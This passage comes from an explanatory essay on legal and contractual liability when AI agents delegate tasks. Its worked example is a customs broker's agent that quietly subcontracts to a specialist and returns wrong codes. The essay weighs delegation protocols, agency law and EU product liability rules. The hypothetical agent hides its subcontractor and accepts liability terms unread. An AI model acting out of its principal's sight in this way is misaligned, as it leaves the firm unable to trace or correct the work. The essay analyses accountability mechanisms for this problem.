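Their proposal also covers an agent that delegates to another. The first agent sends its limits along with the task, and the second restates them in a structured form for the first agent or its user to approve. The second agent later provides a receipt listing its actions and the data it used. If the broker's agent had followed this procedure honestly, the importer would have learned about the specialist from its receipt. But South and colleagues acknowledge that another company may have to enforce the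 limits on its own systems, in which case the arrangement depends on that company's reliability.

Similar proposals aim mainly to keep agents from exceeding their authority. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) requires a service to check every delegation in the chain and forbids agents to pass on more permission than they have. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) ties each agent to an accountable human owner. In its example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 during a set period, and she can withdraw the permission early.

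These limits would reduce the damage from an agent that spent too much or opened the wrong files. They wouldn't have prevented the fine, because the broker's agent had permission to classify the products and did it badly.

### Checking the work at each step

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, addresses bad work more directly. It would require an agent that hires another to check the result, sign a report on it and send the report up the chain. The importer would check the broker's own work, then the signed evidence that the broker had verified the specialist's. It wouldn't monitor the specialist itself, so it would have to trust the broker's ability to check. An outside body could certify that ability.

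In this case, the broker's agent might have compared the twelve codes with its own incomplete request and approved them. After the fine, the importer could still have used the agent's signed report to identify the specialist and see who had accepted the work. To show the cause, the broker would also need to record what it sent the specialist. It could give the importer a hash of that request on the day of the order and disclose the request itself only in a dispute. The importer could then confirm that the broker hadn't rewritten it.

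Gong lists what people must be able to reconstruct after an agent's transaction, including who authorised it, what limits applied, which supplier the agent chose and whether the supplier delivered. AP2's records cover much of the first part of that list. The importer would also need to know whether the supplier's work was correct and what information it was based on.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents delegate a piece of work only if someone can verify the result, and that they divide the work further until that is possible. This suits writing computer code that comes with automatic tests, but it suits assigning customs codes to products less well because some products have no published ruling to compare with.

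They also propose that providers put down a deposit before starting. The caller can challenge the result within an agreed period by putting down an equal amount, and a panel of human experts or AI agents decides any dispute that software can't. An error discovered after that period still lowers the provider's reputation, but the provider may owe nothing. With a 30-day period, the importer would have lost its chance to claim the deposit about seven months before the fine. A period of several years would protect the importer, but the broker would have money locked up for every order it had recently completed.

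In this framework, each party is responsible to the one that contracted it. The importer has no contract with the specialist, so it claims from the broker, which is liable even if the specialist it subcontracted was at fault. The broker then claims from the specialist.

For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. If the broker accepted liability, it would owe the importer $6,000 even if the specialist had gone out of business. If it asked for new authority, the importer would learn about the specialist before the specialist received any data. However, a firm that gets such requests all day may start approving them without reading them, which Tomašev and colleagues recognise as a general risk of human oversight.

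### Contracts that software makes

The broker's terms may limit its liability, and the importer's agent may have accepted them without anyone at the firm reading them. South and colleagues discuss two bodies of law relevant to whether those terms bind the importer.

In the United States, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a valid agreement. The act also gives some protection against errors. Suppose the importer and broker agree that the broker's software will always repeat the quantity back before accepting an order. If the importer's agent orders 2,000 codes instead of 200 and the broker's software skips this step, the importer may be able to avoid paying for the extra 1,800. This protection doesn't apply when the order is correct but the broker carries it out badly.

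The law of agency determines when someone's acts bind the person they act for. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a firm can be responsible for an act that an outsider reasonably believed it had authorised, even if it hadn't. The broker could argue that an agent with the importer's credentials and money appeared to have authority to accept its terms. South and colleagues consider it uncertain how courts will apply such doctrines to AI agents. The importer would have a stronger case if the signed pass its agent presented had barred the agent from accepting limits on liability.

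They also describe a dispute in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its website's chatbot had given. The judge held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its own digital infrastructure. By the same reasoning, the broker could hardly deny responsibility for its agent's codes. But the case involved one company's chatbot and a customer, so the judge didn't have to divide a loss between two companies. The July attack on Hugging Face involved another company's agents, but Hugging Face hadn't hired them. Neither case is a close precedent for a dispute between the importer, the broker and the specialist.

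### What EU product liability law covers

If the importer is in the European Union, it might hope to rely on the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The old rules still cover earlier products, so both regimes will apply for a while, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Member states must also write the directive into national law. By June, only Hungary had done so and ten others had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

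The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or is reached over a network. A provider therefore can't avoid liability just by keeping its agent on its own servers. But the directive doesn't apply to services as such or to information. If the broker's staff classified the products by hand and sent the codes over A2A, the broker would be providing a service. If software classified them, it would be a product, but the broker could argue that a list of codes is only information. The directive doesn't discuss agents that do a professional's job, so courts may have to decide.

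The importer would get no compensation in any case. The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. A fine is a purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also distinguishes harm to people from lost money, and reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by an AI agent.

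The result could be different if the missing column led to an injury. Suppose the specialist's agent also described a cleaning product as harmless, the importer left off a warning, and a customer burned her hands. She could claim compensation from the product's manufacturer and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, from the importer too. She might also try to claim from the companies behind the agents, but a court would have to accept that their software was defective and had caused the burn.

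The specialist's agent could then count as a component of the broker's. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the main product can't perform one of its functions without it and the main product's manufacturer has allowed the connection. The customer could demand the full amount from either company, and the two would divide it between themselves. (If the specialist is a small business, its contract with the broker can waive the broker's right to recover the money.)

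The manufacturer of the importer's own agent would be in a safer position. Under the directive, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands. It would have a weaker defence if it presented the broker's agent as part of its own product.

The directive also makes it easier for injured people to prove their claims. If a claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the injured person may need to show only that a defect was likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. These rules would help the importer obtain the broker's request to the specialist, but they don't cover a firm that has lost money.

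Liability for an installed skill depends largely on whether it was supplied commercially. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the author of a hobby skill would not be liable, but a company that built the skill into a commercial product could be.

To prevent damage, the EU's AI Act places heavier obligations on systems that could do more harm, but it leaves compensation mostly to national law, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). A proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to address some of the remaining problems, but the European Commission withdrew it in late 2025.

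Some politicians want to bring liability rules back, but lawmakers were split over this in late October, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to an AI system. For now, the importer would have to rely on its contract with the broker and on national law.

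### Caller, provider or directory

It makes sense for the importer to answer to the customs authority first. The authority shouldn't have to trace a code through three companies before it can collect a fine. How much the importer can then recover depends largely on the contracts. The table compares three arrangements, ignoring legal costs and assuming that the broker and specialist are equally to blame:

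| Terms | Importer bears | Broker bears | Specialist bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each provider's liability limited to the price of its job | $5,850 | $140 | $10 |
| Broker fully liable; specialist's liability limited to $10 | $0 | $5,990 | $10 |
| Both fully liable | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The argument for the first arrangement is that only the importer knows what a mistake would cost. Another customer might want the same 200 codes for a rough estimate of import duties, where an error costs almost nothing. If one order in 200 leads to a $6,000 fine, covering those fines in full costs the broker $30 per order on average. A broker that had to offer this cover to everyone would probably charge about $180 instead of $150, and the second customer would pay for protection it didn't need.

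But a low limit also removes the specialist's reason to be careful. Suppose it could check each request for missing facts at a cost of $5, and this reduced the risk of a fine from one in 200 to one in 1,000. The check would prevent an average of $24 in fines per order, so it is worth making. But a specialist that can lose only $10 would save an average of four cents per order. If it had to pay $3,000 of each fine, it would save an average of $12, which is more than the check costs.

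Full liability is therefore the better default for work like this, where a mistake is expensive and the provider can prevent it more cheaply than the caller. The broker could still offer a lower price to customers who accept a limit, if a person at the firm, not just its agent, agrees to it. The broker should also be liable for the specialist's share, since a right to recover $3,000 from a company with $500 in the bank is worth little. The broker can better avoid that risk because it chose the specialist and can demand proof of insurance, while the importer didn't know the specialist existed.

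There is less reason to hold the directory liable for wrong codes, because it never receives the product table or the result. If it had to pay whenever a listed agent made a mistake, it would probably admit only large, well-known providers and exclude new customs specialists, which an open directory is supposed to help people find.

A directory can know whom it lists, however. Under the EU directive, an online platform through which consumers buy from traders can be liable if it makes it look as though it supplies the product itself or controls the trader, and then fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of the injured person's request. A similar duty would suit agent directories, including those that serve businesses. The provider's name is optional on an agent card, and a directory that might have to pay for an anonymous provider's mistakes would have a reason to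 ask for it. A directory that labelled an agent "verified for customs work" without ever testing it should also have to answer for that claim.
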